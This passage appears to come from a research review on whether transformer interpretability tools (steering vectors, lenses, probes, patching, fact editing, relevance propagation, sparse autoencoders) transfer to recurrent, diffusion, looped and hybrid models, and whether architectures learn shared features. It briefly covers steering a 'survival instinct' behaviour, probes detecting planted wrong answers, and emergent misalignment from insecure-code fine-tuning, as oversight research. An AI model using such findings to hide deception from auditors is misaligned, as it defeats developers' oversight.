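Researchers keep proposing improvements to the transformer, but most fail when others test them. In 2021, Narang and colleagues tried more than 40 modifications on a model with about 220 million weights and found that most brought no benefit in a controlled comparison. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer proposals and larger models in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*.

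Researchers trained a standard transformer with 1.2 billion weights and 19 modified versions, all on the same 23 billion tokens with the same settings, and scored them on twelve benchmarks. They trained the standard model three times from different random starting points to measure how much scores vary by chance. Those three runs averaged 48.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. Six modifications scored more than two standard deviations above that average, six scored more than two below it, and seven made no clear difference. Among 19 comparisons, a few will look good by chance, and only two gains remained after a correction for this. The larger gain was 0.9 percentage points. The other came from a new arrangement of the normalisation steps, but models with that arrangement failed to train at three billion weights in all three attempts.

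The modifications may have some benefit. The seven promising ones that completed training at three billion weights all beat the standard model of that size, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. But Zhao and colleagues ran that standard model only once, so an unlucky run could account for part of the difference.

Two changes to the residual stream lowered the score, hyper-connections by 2.0 points and attention residuals by 6.1, even though DeepSeek and Moonshot use versions of them in models hundreds of times larger. One reason may be that the code allowed only part of the hyper-connections design, without the constraint that DeepSeek added to make it stable. Another may be that every design was trained with settings that suit the standard transformer, which puts unfamiliar designs at a disadvantage. Zhao and colleagues also suggest that the benefits may appear only at larger scale. They say that DeepSeek-V3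 uses hyper-connections, but DeepSeek's report lists them among the changes made after V3.

Moonshot says K3's training was about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's, but that figure combines the effects of the new architecture with those of better data and training recipes, so nobody has shown publicly how much attention residuals contribute. The comparison by Zhao and colleagues leaves out linear attention and state-space layers, so it isn't evidence against hybrids. It does explain why a company would hesitate to risk a very large training run on a design that has produced good results only for its inventors.

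### The Frankle–Rush wager

In 2022 two researchers, Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush, bet on whether the transformer would last. Frankle bet that a "Transformer-like" model would still have the best results on most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027. The bet remains open until that date.

On Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a play-money market on the wager, yes stood at 64% in April 2026, up from 56% in August 2025. A similar Metaculus question, *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024), was at 98% in November 2025, up from 90% that February. The wording can't explain the gap, because the Metaculus question covers "transformer" models rather than "Transformer-like" ones, which if anything makes yes harder. Neither number deserves much weight, since the Metaculus question had 19 forecasters and the Manifold market uses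 play money.

In October 2025, the Manifold market *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027* put the probability of a transformer-like architecture at 63%, on very little trading. Its creator's definition requires multi-head self-attention and lists permitted modifications. In an older Manifold market, *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?*, a result too close to call counts as yes, and traders asked whether Mamba and diffusion models would qualify.

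The same uncertainty runs through the discussion of the wager. One trader reported asking Rush about mixtures of experts and hearing that they count as long as the experts are transformers. Another asked about Jamba, which mixes Mamba and attention layers, and the page records no ruling from either bettor. The eleven leading open-weight models in Tan and colleagues' comparison show how much depends on such rulings:

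| What counts as a transformer | Models that qualify |
|---|---|
| Softmax attention and an ordinary MLP in every layer, as in 2017 | 0 of 11 |
| Softmax attention in every layer, including compressed and selective kinds | 6 of 11 |
| Softmax attention in at least some layers | 11 of 11 |

"Transformer-like" most naturally means something close to the last row, and on that reading 64% looks too low. But closed models hold most of the top benchmark positions, so the bettors may have to settle the bet without knowing how those models work.

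### Parts replaced one at a time

Publicly documented models have replaced parts of the transformer gradually, with some reversals. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes a recent case. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, 69 of its 93 layers used a form of linear attention and 24 used a compressed form of softmax attention. K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released in November, keeps the 69 linear-attention layers but replaces the attention in the other 24 with a kind that reads only selected tokens. DeepSeek-V4 keeps the basic transformer and most of V3's mixture-of-experts design but changes the attention and the residual stream. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, went from seven linear-attention layers per softmax layer to softmax attention throughout, and then to mostly sparse attention.

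Kimi K3 keeps the outline of the 2017 transformer, but small changes have added up to leave little of the original detail. It uses linear attention in three quarters of its layers and experts in place of single MLPs, and it does not connect them with a plain running sum.

Gradual change is easier for alignment researchers to deal with than a break, because they can identify which part changed and which methods relied on it. The label "transformer" doesn't reliably predict which methods will still apply. DeepSeek calls V4 a transformer, and all its token-mixing layers use attention, but it no longer has the single residual stream that the logit lens and tuned lens assume. Qwen3.5 is less clearly a transformer, since most of its token mixing is recurrent, but it keeps that stream. A lens designed for older transformers therefore fits Qwen3.5 better than DeepSeek-V4.

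## Do methods built for transformers work on other architectures?

In principle, Mamba meets the requirements for probes, steering vectors and both lenses, and several groups have now tried such methods on Mamba and other architectures. Methods that only read or change an activation vector have mostly worked on recurrent models with little modification. Methods that trace information through particular components have needed new derivations. On looped models, a lens can fail in a way that could be mistaken for a real result.

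### Steering, lenses and probes on recurrent models

*Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo et al., AAAI 2025; preprint 2024) compares recurrent models with transformers of about the same size. It pairs Mamba 2.8B with BTLM-3B, which was trained on the same dataset, so differences in data are unlikely to explain differences in the results. It also pairs RWKV-v5 7B with Llama-2-7B, a looser match.

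For steering, the researchers used two-choice questions about seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal, hallucination and survival instinct. In one question, the model is told that its developers want it to use more slang and asked whether it consents. They computed the steering vectors from the activations at the answer letter.

The largest shift in the probability of a behaviour was 0.15 for survival instinct in Mamba (for example, from 50% to 65%) and 0.2 for hallucination in BTLM. These maxima are for different behaviours, each at the layer where steering worked best, so they aren't a direct comparison of how steerable the two models are. Sycophancy and refusal barely moved in either model. In the larger pair, RWKV shifted less than Llama on some behaviours but more predictably; with Llama, stronger steering sometimes had a weaker effect.

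Recurrent models also offer a place to intervene that transformers lack, the recurrent state, and a researcher can compute a steering vector for it:

state vector = average state with the behaviour − average state without it.

The closest thing in a transformer to RWKV's state is the list of stored keys and values, which grows with every token. Paulo and colleagues demonstrated state steering with one pair of instructions, "Use French" and "Write in English". They computed the difference between the resulting states and added half of it to RWKV's state once, just before the model answered a request for a story about dogs. The model wrote the story in French. In ordinary steering they added the vector at every token, but here the state carried the effect forward.

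State steering also shifted the seven behaviours, though combining it with ordinary steering helped only slightly. Paulo and colleagues suggest this is because a change to the residual stream already alters the state.

On Mamba and RWKV, the tuned lens had lower perplexity (roughly, the number of tokens a prediction is spread across) than the logit lens at every layer, and its perplexity fell steadily with depth, as it does in transformers. Mamba's early layers were harder to read, probably because these Mamba models use the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors into token scores, which makes the lenses return the current input token in early layers. Sharing the matrix is a design choice unrelated to recurrence, and some transformers do it too.

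The probing experiment is the closest of the three to a problem in alignment. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned models on eleven tasks to answer correctly if the prompt contained the name Alice and wrongly if it contained Bob. They trained probes on easy Alice questions and tested whether the probes could recover the correct answers to hard Bob questions. A developer who can check a model's honesty only on questions she can answer herself is in a similar position. The results are AUROC scores, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

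Six ways of training a probe on the easy Alice questions averaged between 0.71 and 0.78 on Mamba, and between 0.66 and 0.75 on BTLM. (The paper's summary table gives one BTLM score as 0.52, but the task-by-task scores behind it average 0.71.) The averages hide large differences between tasks, as six of the eleven show:

| Task | Mamba, average AUROC | BTLM, average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a text | 0.92 | 0.92 |
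| Science questions | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Authors of books | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Subtraction | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Modular addition | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Squaring | 0.50 | 0.51 |

The probes failed on the same two tasks in both models. On modular addition, Mamba's own answers to hard questions scored only 0.59 even when the prompt contained Alice, so there may have been little knowledge to recover. One unsupervised method, trained on Alice and Bob questions together, scored 0.54 on both models. Most of the failures therefore depended on the task or the method rather than the architecture. A detector meant to flag when a model switched from Alice's answers to Bob's did slightly worse on Mamba, scoring 0.76 to 0.82, compared with 0.81 to 0.85 on the other model.

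Paulo and colleagues conclude that the tools they tried largely work "out-of-the-box" on recurrent models. This is good evidence for those tools, which did not include circuit methods.

### Editing facts in a model without MLPs

Finding and changing a stored fact depends more on the architecture. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024) tested this on Mamba 2.8B and on Pythia 2.8B, a transformer.

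They began with activation patching, which measures how much one activation contributes to an answer. A researcher runs the model on "Michael Jordan professionally played" and saves the activations. She then runs it on "Pelé professionally played", and runs that prompt again with one activation replaced by its saved counterpart. If p is the probability of "basketball" in each run, the effect of the activation is

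(p with the patch − p for Pelé) / (p for Jordan − p for Pelé).

With probabilities of 0.45, 0.10 and 0.80, the effect is (0.45 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10) = 0.5, so this one activation restores half of the difference. The procedure works on any model whose activations a researcher can replace, and it worked on Mamba without trouble.

To change the fact, Sen Sharma and colleagues used rank-one model editing (ROME), which alters one matrix in an MLP. ROME treats the matrix W as a memory that returns a value when given a key. Let k be the key for Emmanuel Macron, and v a value that would make the model call him the president of England. ROME adds a correction Δ for which

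(W + Δ)k ≈ v,

while disturbing other facts as little as possible. Mamba has no MLPs, so the researchers had to find another matrix to edit.

Each Mamba layer has three matrices that could be edited. One feeds the state-space computation, one controls a gate on its result, and one writes the layer's output to the residual stream. The gate matrix seemed the natural substitute for an MLP because its output doesn't pass through the part of the layer that moves information between tokens. Sen Sharma and colleagues tried all three matrices in every layer on 2,000 invented facts. They checked whether each edit took effect, still worked when the prompt was reworded, and left related facts alone. Edits to the gate matrix often worked but became abruptly less reliable in some middle layers, and the output matrix gave the best results. The researchers could identify a reasonable place to edit by analogy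 with transformers, but they needed the full search to find the best one.

Attention knock-out, a way to find which tokens a model draws on, carried over to Mamba only in part. In a transformer, a researcher can stop one token from attending to a particular earlier token. Mamba mixes neighbouring tokens and applies a non-linear function before it updates the state, which makes it hard to remove one token's contribution to a single later token. Sen Sharma and colleagues instead replaced a token's input to this process with an average, which blocked what it passed to all later tokens. They could still see roughly when the model moved information about the subject, but they could not isolate the role of the last token because the intervention also affected every token in between.

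### Relevance scores that no longer add up

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) assigns each word of the input a share of the responsibility for the output. It works backwards through the network, and the shares at each layer should add up to the same total. *MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) started from a basic version of LRP, which multiplies each input by its gradient, and found three parts of Mamba where the total changes.

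The gate is the simplest of these, because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. Suppose the input is x = 3 and the two quantities are 2x and x, so the output is 2x² = 18. The derivative is 4x = 12, and multiplying it by the input gives a relevance of 36, twice the output. MambaLRP treats half of the product as a constant when it takes the derivative, which reduces the relevance to 18, the same as the output.

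In the state-space layer, the total changes because the factors for retaining, writing and reading information depend on the current token. MambaLRP treats those factors as constants too, and uses a similar rule for the activation function. The new rules are easy to program once somebody has derived them.

The old method would have run on Mamba and scored every word, but the scores would have been misleading. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested this by deleting words in order of their supposed importance. Random scores get about zero on this measure. On film reviews with Mamba 2.8B, gradient times input got −0.04. LRP with existing rules for the other layers, but none for Mamba's own parts, got 0.82, and MambaLRP got 1.16. In a separate test on film reviews, leaving out the state-space rule cut MambaLRP's score by 71%, compared with 13% for the gate rule and 2% for the activation function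 rule.

### Diffusion models

In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that because a diffusion language model makes repeated passes, researchers using sparse autoencoders have to make two choices: whether to train on activations at blank or filled positions, and where and when to add a feature's direction during generation.

Wang and colleagues trained both kinds of autoencoder on two diffusion models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B, and steered the models at each of 30 passes. Many of the autoencoders' features were interpretable, in the sense that another language model could use a feature's description to predict which texts would activate it.

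Wang and colleagues scored steering by how strongly the intended concept appeared, with an adjustment for fluency. Dream beat Qwen-2.5-7B, a comparable ordinary transformer, in five of the six layers tested. Dream scored 0.38 to Qwen's −0.02 in the deepest layer, while Qwen led by 0.14 to 0.11 in one middle layer. Wang and colleagues put Dream's typical advantage in deep layers at two to ten times, but in the other deep layer it scored 0.24 to Qwen's 0.15, which is only 1.6 times as high. Dream was also steered at all positions on every pass, so its higher scores may reflect this repetition rather than better features.

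When researchers replace a model's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction, the model's predictions normally get slightly worse, and a small loss suggests that the reconstruction is faithful. In Dream's early layers, the predictions sometimes got better, so the autoencoder must have changed the computation. A small loss is therefore a less reliable sign of faithfulness there than in an ordinary transformer.

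*Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Shnaidman, Feiglin et al., 2025) found that steering can also change a safety behaviour in diffusion models, but that the steering direction did not transfer reliably to an ordinary transformer.

Barez and colleagues think the mechanistic understanding of diffusion models is still lacking. Many interpretability studies use the predicted next token, such as "yes" or "no", to infer what a model will do, but a diffusion model predicts many positions at once.

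### Looped models and latent reasoning

The clearest failures come from looped models. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied Huginn, a looped model built by Geiping and colleagues that has four layers in its repeated block. The paper used the logit lens and a "coda lens", which runs an activation vector through the model's last two layers before decoding it.

The two lenses gave different readings of the same activations. After the fourth layer of the block, the logit lens gave unrelated words such as "friendships", while the coda lens gave digits, which fit the arithmetic the model was doing. After the first layer, the logit lens gave digits and the coda lens gave general words such as "answer". A researcher using only one lens might have concluded that the numbers disappeared and returned on every pass.

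Lu and colleagues then looked for signs of step-by-step reasoning. A model that works out 2 × 3 + 1 in steps should reach 6 before 7. In 67 problems that Huginn solved, the intermediate and final results rose in the rankings together, with the final result ahead at first. In most examples the order reversed around the sixth pass, but Lu and colleagues don't explain why. They found little evidence of latent reasoning but didn't rule it out.

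Huginn may not have been reasoning in steps when it answered without writing out its reasoning. It scored below 5% on a standard set of school maths problems that way, no matter how many passes it made, compared with 25% to 38% when it wrote out its reasoning. The range depends on how strictly the answers are marked.

A lens can also miss content that is there, as Wang and Reid (2026) found in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*. They adapted the Jacobian lens to Huginn and to Ouro-2.6B, which runs all 48 of its layers four times. They treated each use of a layer as a separate layer, so Ouro has 192 layers under this method.

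A lens fitted to the model's final layer, as one would for an ordinary transformer, showed only punctuation during Ouro's first three loops. Separate lenses fitted to the end of each loop showed meaningful content from the second loop onwards. An auditor using only the final-layer lens could have concluded that most of the computation contained nothing of interest.

To see what went wrong, Wang and Reid used a riddle about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot". The model has to identify Italy, which the prompt never mentions. The lens could carry the concept from the middle layers to the end of a loop, but not from the second loop into the third, although the activations represented Italy in both. Ouro's training requires a usable prediction at the end of every loop. Wang and Reid conclude that each loop turns its results into a form close to output tokens, and the next loop encodes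 them again. Huginn has no such requirement, but the lens still worked over only about two passes there.

Interventions also had to change. In Ouro, they had to continue through all the remaining loops, because each loop tended to restore the original content. Huginn could put into words the content it had computed itself in 98% of cases, but did so in none of 97 attempts with content that Wang and Reid injected.

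*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion about models that, like Coconut, pass activation vectors forward instead of written words. It presents evidence that, in models with up to eight billion weights, these vectors encode meaningful reasoning steps and researchers can steer them. Such models may be easier to study than Huginn because each latent thought is a separate vector in a known location.

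### Mixture-of-experts models

Barez and colleagues point out a difficulty with patching in mixture-of-experts models, which are far more common than looped ones. Replacing an activation in one layer can make the routers in later layers choose different experts. If the output changes, the researcher can't easily tell whether the replaced information mattered in itself or only because replacing it changed the experts. She could rerun the model with the original experts held fixed, but it would then be doing something it doesn't normally do.

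The number of experts is also a problem because some models have 256 or more per layer, and a circuit could run through many combinations of them. These objections are based on the design, and Barez and colleagues don't give measurements of how much they matter in practice.

### What porting costs

Porting has taken fairly little time and compute so far. Mamba appeared in December 2023, and by April 2024 Sen Sharma and colleagues had adapted patching and fact editing to it. Wang and Reid needed at most three GPUs, and fitting a set of lenses took them a few hours.

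Checking that the port works is harder, because a bad one may give misleading results without an error message. For example, a standard tool for recording activations, when attached to a looped model, keeps only those from the last pass. Wang and Reid document three such silent failures. They trust a lens reading only if it ranks a known concept well above chance and if an intervention along the same direction changes the model's behaviour.

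All of this work used models with public weights. If a method needs activations, outsiders can't port it to a closed model, and even the developer's own staff may have little time to do so before a release.

Barez and colleagues judge that "at least a few" techniques can transfer beyond transformers, with varying success. They consider two questions still open: how recurrent models store and update information in their states, and how to trace causes from one update to the next. Their assessment seems fair, and the experiments also leave large gaps. The alternative models had at most eight billion weights, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Paulo and colleagues tested methods on seven behaviours and on planted wrong answers, and Shnaidman and colleagues tested them on a safety behaviour, but most of the other tests concerned facts, arithmetic or the tone of a text. A method could pass these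 tests and still miss a model's efforts to deceive its developers.

Like standard transformers, Mamba, RWKV, Dream, LLaDA, Ouro and Huginn have a single residual stream, which is the part of the model that steering vectors, lenses and probes mostly use. Success on these models is therefore much weaker evidence that the methods will work on models with several streams, such as DeepSeek-V4.

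## Do different architectures learn the same internal structures?

Findings about transformers may not carry over to a new architecture, even when the research methods do. Whether they do depends on universality, the hypothesis that different networks trained on similar data learn similar features and circuits. If the hypothesis is true, a researcher who finds a transformer feature for deceiving the user can expect to find a similar one in a model with a different architecture.

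Hardly anyone expects the hypothesis to be simply true or false. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) expect models with different architectures to fall somewhere between being identical inside and running unrelated algorithms. The hypothesis also combines several claims, some of which could be true while others are false. Two models might learn the same features but connect them differently, or carry out the same steps with different parts.

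### Matching features in Pythia and Mamba

Wang and colleagues compared Pythia-160M, a transformer with 12 layers, and Mamba-130M, which has 24. Both models learned from the same dataset and use the same tokenizer, so differences in data can't explain differences in the results.

They first tried to match individual neurons. Earlier work had found that 1% to 5% of neurons match between transformers trained from different random starting points. Between Pythia and Mamba, almost none did, which is unsurprising because Mamba has no MLPs. So they trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream after every layer of both models, each with 24,576 features, and ran the two models on the same million tokens. The score for Pythia's feature i is its correlation with the most similar feature anywhere in Mamba:

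ρᵢ = the maximum over j of corr(pᵢ, mⱼ),

where pᵢ lists how strongly the Pythia feature responds to each token, and mⱼ does the same for Mamba's feature j. A score of 1 means that the two responses rise and fall in exact proportion.

The scores averaged 0.74. That average is hard to interpret without a baseline, because training is partly random and even identical designs produce different features. The researchers therefore repeated the search on a second Pythia trained with a different random seed, and on a second set of autoencoders for the original Pythia.

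| Where the best match came from | Mean correlation |
|---|---|
| Mamba | 0.74 |
| A second Pythia with another random seed | 0.76 |
| A second set of autoencoders on the same Pythia | 0.81 |

Retraining the autoencoders alone lowers the average score by 0.19, retraining the transformer as well lowers it by another 0.05, and changing the architecture lowers it by only 0.02 more. Matching features also appeared at similar relative depths. For example, a feature in Pythia's layer 5 was most likely to have its match around Mamba's layer 10. The same experiment on RWKV gave nearly the same results, with slightly lower scores.

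Simple features tended to match better than complex ones. More than 30% of Pythia's features had a match above 0.95, but Wang and colleagues inspected such pairs and found that most of the features responded to a single token, such as a punctuation mark, a digit or a prefix. More complex features mostly scored between 0.3 and 0.8, and features below 0.2 usually had no discernible meaning. GPT-4o's complexity ratings showed the same pattern.

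Both models receive the opening bracket as a distinct token, so we should expect both to represent it. A feature for deception is far more complex than a single-token feature. The study doesn't establish whether two complex features with a correlation of 0.5 represent the same concept with different strengths or two concepts that often occur together.

Wang and colleagues subtracted each feature's score against the second Pythia from its score against Mamba to cancel out complexity. The difference was close to zero for more than 60% of features. This is a fair way to isolate the effect of architecture, but they also conclude that these features are present in both designs, although a meaningless feature that scores 0.1 against both models would also have a difference of zero. Mamba also had a small advantage because its 24 autoencoders offered twice as many candidates as the second Pythia's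 12.

The result is still good evidence that, in small models, switching between these architectures changes the features only slightly more than changing the random seed does. It is weaker evidence about the features that matter for alignment, and both models are more than ten thousand times smaller than Kimi K3.

### A reported match of 99.98%

A later comparison sounds far more decisive. Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, report that 99.98% of Mamba-130M's features align strongly with features of Pythia-70M. They used one middle layer of each model and ten million tokens of Wikipedia. Their measure was Jaccard similarity, which ignores how strongly a feature responds:

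J = (tokens on which both features are active) / (tokens on which at least one is active).

Nagaraj and colleagues classed every feature with J above 0.35 as aligned, and 12,285 of Mamba's 12,288 features passed. Scores across all the features ranged from 0.23 to about 0.41. If two features are each active on 100 tokens, they pass the threshold by sharing 52 of them and reach the highest score by sharing 58 (J = 58/142).

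The researchers chose that cut-off after seeing the range of scores and had no chance baseline to compare it with. If two unrelated features are each active on a fraction p of tokens, their expected similarity is about p/(2 − p). That is 0.005 for features active on 1% of tokens but 0.35 for features active on 52%, which is enough to count as aligned. Taking the best of 32,768 Pythia candidates further raises the score that chance would produce.

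The absence of high scores is also hard to reconcile with the earlier study. If both models have features that respond only to a single token, the matching pairs should score close to 1. None may have come near that because the layers and autoencoders differ, or because the measure counts even the faintest response as fully active.

Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge that their categories only describe the observed scores and that future work should sample random pairs to establish a baseline. They also note that the Pythia dictionary is nearly three times as large as Mamba's, which may inflate the matches. Until someone runs those controls, the 99.98% figure isn't usable evidence for or against universality.

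### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The same problem with chance has cast doubt on a broader claim, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that increasingly capable models converge on a shared representation of the world, even when they differ in architecture, data, or whether they process text or images. Researchers test this by comparing how two models arrange the same set of inputs, rather than by matching features one by one. Global measures compare the pattern of similarities among all the inputs, while local measures check whether each input has the same nearest neighbours in both models.

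Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two ways such scores can rise without any real similarity. With a fixed number of inputs, global measures give higher scores to models with longer activation vectors, even when the vectors are unrelated. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best result. That means choosing from 144 comparisons for two 12-layer models and 6,400 for two 80-layer models. Larger models could therefore appear to converge just because they are larger.

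The remedy is to shuffle one model's inputs, so that its vector for "dog" is paired with the other model's vector for "treaty", and recompute the score many times. The researcher then reports only the amount by which the original score exceeds the shuffled ones. If she reports the best of 6,400 comparisons, she also takes the best of 6,400 in each shuffle. After this correction, the global convergence largely disappeared. Models, even text and image models, still agreed well beyond chance on which items were nearest neighbours, but not on the distances between them. Gröger and colleagues call the surviving claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

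*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) quotes Huh and colleagues' original observation that one common global measure showed only "a very weak trend". The interpretation is still disputed. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the global and local measures also differ in what they compare, so the contrast between their results doesn't by itself show that models agree only within small neighbourhoods.

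The dispute is mainly about whether models become more alike as they grow, which matters less for alignment research than the method of correction does. Findings could carry over between two language models that are similar enough, even if models don't become more similar with size. The method of correction matters because both feature studies also report the best match among a very large number of candidates, and neither repeated its search on shuffled data. This concern is partly reduced for Wang and colleagues, because a search for the best match in their neuron comparison found almost nothing.

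### An induction circuit without attention heads

Two models with correlated features contain similar information, but they may not use it in the same way. Wang and colleagues therefore also looked for the induction circuit in Mamba. In a transformer, this circuit consists of two attention heads that complete "A B … A" with "B".

They used path patching, a form of activation patching that lets a change affect the output only along chosen routes. Each prompt had a counterpart in which another token replaced B. One layer at a time, the researchers replaced Mamba's recurrent state just before the second A with the state from the counterpart. In layer 17, this lowered the score for B by 8 to 10, whether the two As were 8 or 128 tokens apart. A fall of 8 makes B about 3,000 times less likely relative to a token whose score hasn't changed. The next most consistent effect, in layer 20, was between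 0.7 and 2.

Wang and colleagues traced the information further back and found that it enters layer 17's state one token late, a delay they call "off-by-one". In a text that begins "Vera Lindqvist said", the layer stores the pair of names while processing "said" rather than "Lindqvist". A short convolution, which mixes each token with the three before it, brings the two names together.

| Step | In a transformer | In Mamba |
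|---|---|---|
| Combine A with B | An attention head records the preceding token | A convolution mixes neighbouring tokens |
| Store the pair | In the key and value at B's position | In layer 17's state, one token after B |
| Retrieve B when A returns | A second head looks for a matching key | Layer 17 reads from its state |

Mamba could in principle store the pair without a delay, and the researchers don't know why the delay occurs. They also saw it in preliminary work on another task, in which the model has to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names.

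A researcher who knew the transformer circuit would have predicted the steps correctly and the parts and timing incorrectly. But induction is an easy test of universality. Any model that completes the pattern has to associate A with B and retrieve B later, so much of the algorithm follows from the task. Wang and colleagues also note that they judged the resemblance qualitatively and did not measure it.

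### How hybrid models look up an answer

Hybrid models are a more current test, since many leading open-weight models now mix softmax attention and recurrent layers. Earlier research mostly held that the softmax layers look up information and the recurrent layers compress earlier text. Zeng and colleagues tested this division of labour by giving models eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asking for the value of one key.

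In the nine-billion-weight version of Qwen3.5, one softmax layer, which the researchers call the reader, performs the lookup. The three recurrent layers just before it, called the Address block, determine which entry it looks up. The researchers tested this using two prompts with the same list but different questions. When they copied the block's output at the final token from the first prompt's run into the second's, the model answered the first prompt's question in 97% to 99% of cases. Copying the output of any other recurrent block had no effect.

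The block works by building the reader's query. When the researchers recomputed the query as if the block were missing, the reader favoured the right entry in only about half of the prompts. It still favoured the right entry in every prompt when they recomputed the keys in the same way.

Removing the block outright cut the reader's attention to the right entry from 0.83 to 0.06, but the model still answered every question correctly because later softmax layers recovered the answer. Measuring only accuracy would have wrongly suggested that the block didn't matter.

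Zeng and colleagues find no direct counterpart to the Address block in earlier accounts of retrieval in transformers. Those accounts explain how attention heads read from the text but mostly leave open how the heads' queries arise. Transformers must also build queries, so they may have a counterpart that these accounts don't cover. Either way, someone applying these accounts to Qwen3.5 would have looked at the softmax layers and missed the part that determines what those layers retrieve.

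The researchers then moved whole Address blocks between Qwen3.5 and Granite 4.0, two independently trained families with different recurrent layers. They fitted linear maps to translate activations into and out of the transplanted block, and kept both models' weights fixed.

| Block taken from | Placed in | Accuracy with no block | Accuracy with the borrowed block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Granite 4.0 1B | 0.01 | 0.92 |
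| Granite 4.0 1B | Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Granite 4.0 7B | 0.00 | 0.94 |
| Granite 4.0 7B | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.35 | 0.46 |

For the last row, the researchers removed Qwen's layers after its reader so that they couldn't compensate. With no block replaced, this shortened model had an accuracy of 0.75. The transfer in this row probably failed because the larger Granite model splits the computation across two blocks with a softmax layer between them. The maps alone did not produce the successful transfers, since a linear map in place of the block reached at most 0.28.

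This is stronger evidence for universality than correlated features, because a component from one model worked inside another. However, the task was artificial, and both models have a softmax reader, which may limit the kinds of query any earlier layer could usefully build. The circuit also changed with size within a single model family. In Qwen3.5-27B, no single block could redirect the answer, and removing all the Address blocks left accuracy at 100%. So a finding from a small model can fail to hold in a larger one of the same design.

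### Carrying trained tools between models

If two models represent the same things, a researcher might not even need to retrain her tools. After a known rotation of the residual stream, rotating the probe's weights to match is enough. Between two independently trained models nobody knows the right transformation, but one can estimate a map from examples. The researcher runs both models on the same prompts and fits

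y ≈ Wx + b,

where x is the first model's activation vector and y is the second's. A direction v in the first model then becomes Wv in the second.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, tried this on all 110 ordered pairs of 11 models, which ranged from one billion to 72 billion weights. They needed no labelled examples for the receiving model. One of their tools was a direction that makes a model refuse harmless requests when added to its activations. They measured success as

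recovery = (effect of the carried tool) / (effect of the receiving model's own tool).

Recovery is the increase in refusals caused by a carried direction, as a percentage of the increase caused by the model's own direction. It averaged 54% when the researchers fitted the map on 5,400 ordinary questions. After they added 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests to the map's data, recovery rose to 102%, meaning the carried direction slightly outperformed the model's own. Random directions recovered at most 1%.

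They also carried a direction that scores candidate answers for correctness and a probe that tells positive film reviews from negative ones:

| Tool | Map fitted on ordinary questions | Map also fitted on prompts from the tool's domain |
|---|---|---|
| Added refusal, recovery | 54% | 102% |
| Correctness on ARC science questions, recovery | 16% | 88% |
| Correctness on TruthfulQA, recovery | 77% | 98% |
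| Sentiment probe, accuracy (native probes average 89.5%) | 81.7% | 89.6% |

Armstrong and colleagues attribute the improvement to better coverage. Suppose activations have only two coordinates and the ordinary questions vary only along the first. The data then don't show what the second coordinate corresponds to, so the fitting procedure sets that part of the map to zero. The map would carry over only the first component of a refusal direction of (0.6, 0.8). Adding a few requests that differ along the second coordinate supplies the missing part.

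The ARC result shows that coverage has to be specific. The ordinary questions included 600 from ARC, but without candidate answers, and the correctness direction is applied to a question followed by an answer. Recovery averaged 99% when coverage of the refusal direction was at least 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 4% when coverage was below 0.8. Since the coverage score requires no labels from the receiving model, a researcher could calculate it before relying on a carried tool.

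Transferring the refusal direction between models saves almost no work, because the same 32 requests are enough to build one in the receiving model that has 97% of the full effect. The transfer is mainly useful as evidence that the two models represent refusal in corresponding ways. Transferring the other tools does save work. For example, without labels, the best sentiment probe the researchers could build in the receiving model was 22 points less accurate than that model's native probe.

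A similar experiment earlier in 2026 gave a much less encouraging result. In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, Syed (2026) fine-tuned four models of one to three billion weights on insecure code. Such training can cause harmful behaviour on unrelated questions, and Syed measured one symptom, code appearing in answers to 115 questions that weren't about coding. Subtracting a direction found in the same model removed the code from between 21 and 51 of the answers, and random directions did almost nothing in three of the four models.

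Directions mapped from another model also reduced the number of affected answers by 13 to 46 in six of the twelve pairings, but random directions and directions at right angles to the mapped one did about as well. The reduction therefore doesn't show that the mapped direction carried anything specific about misalignment. Syed suggests that the receiving model may simply be sensitive to disturbance in that region.

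It isn't clear why the two studies disagree. Syed fitted the maps on only 115 prompts, used each model's last layer and studied behaviour produced by fine-tuning, while Armstrong and colleagues mostly used middle layers and also tested larger models. The small number of prompts may not fully explain the difference, because the refusal direction also transferred fully through maps fitted on just 512 harmful and harmless requests. Auditors would be safer building the tool in the model under investigation where possible, and testing any tool transferred from another model against random directions.

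### Comparisons that stay within the transformer

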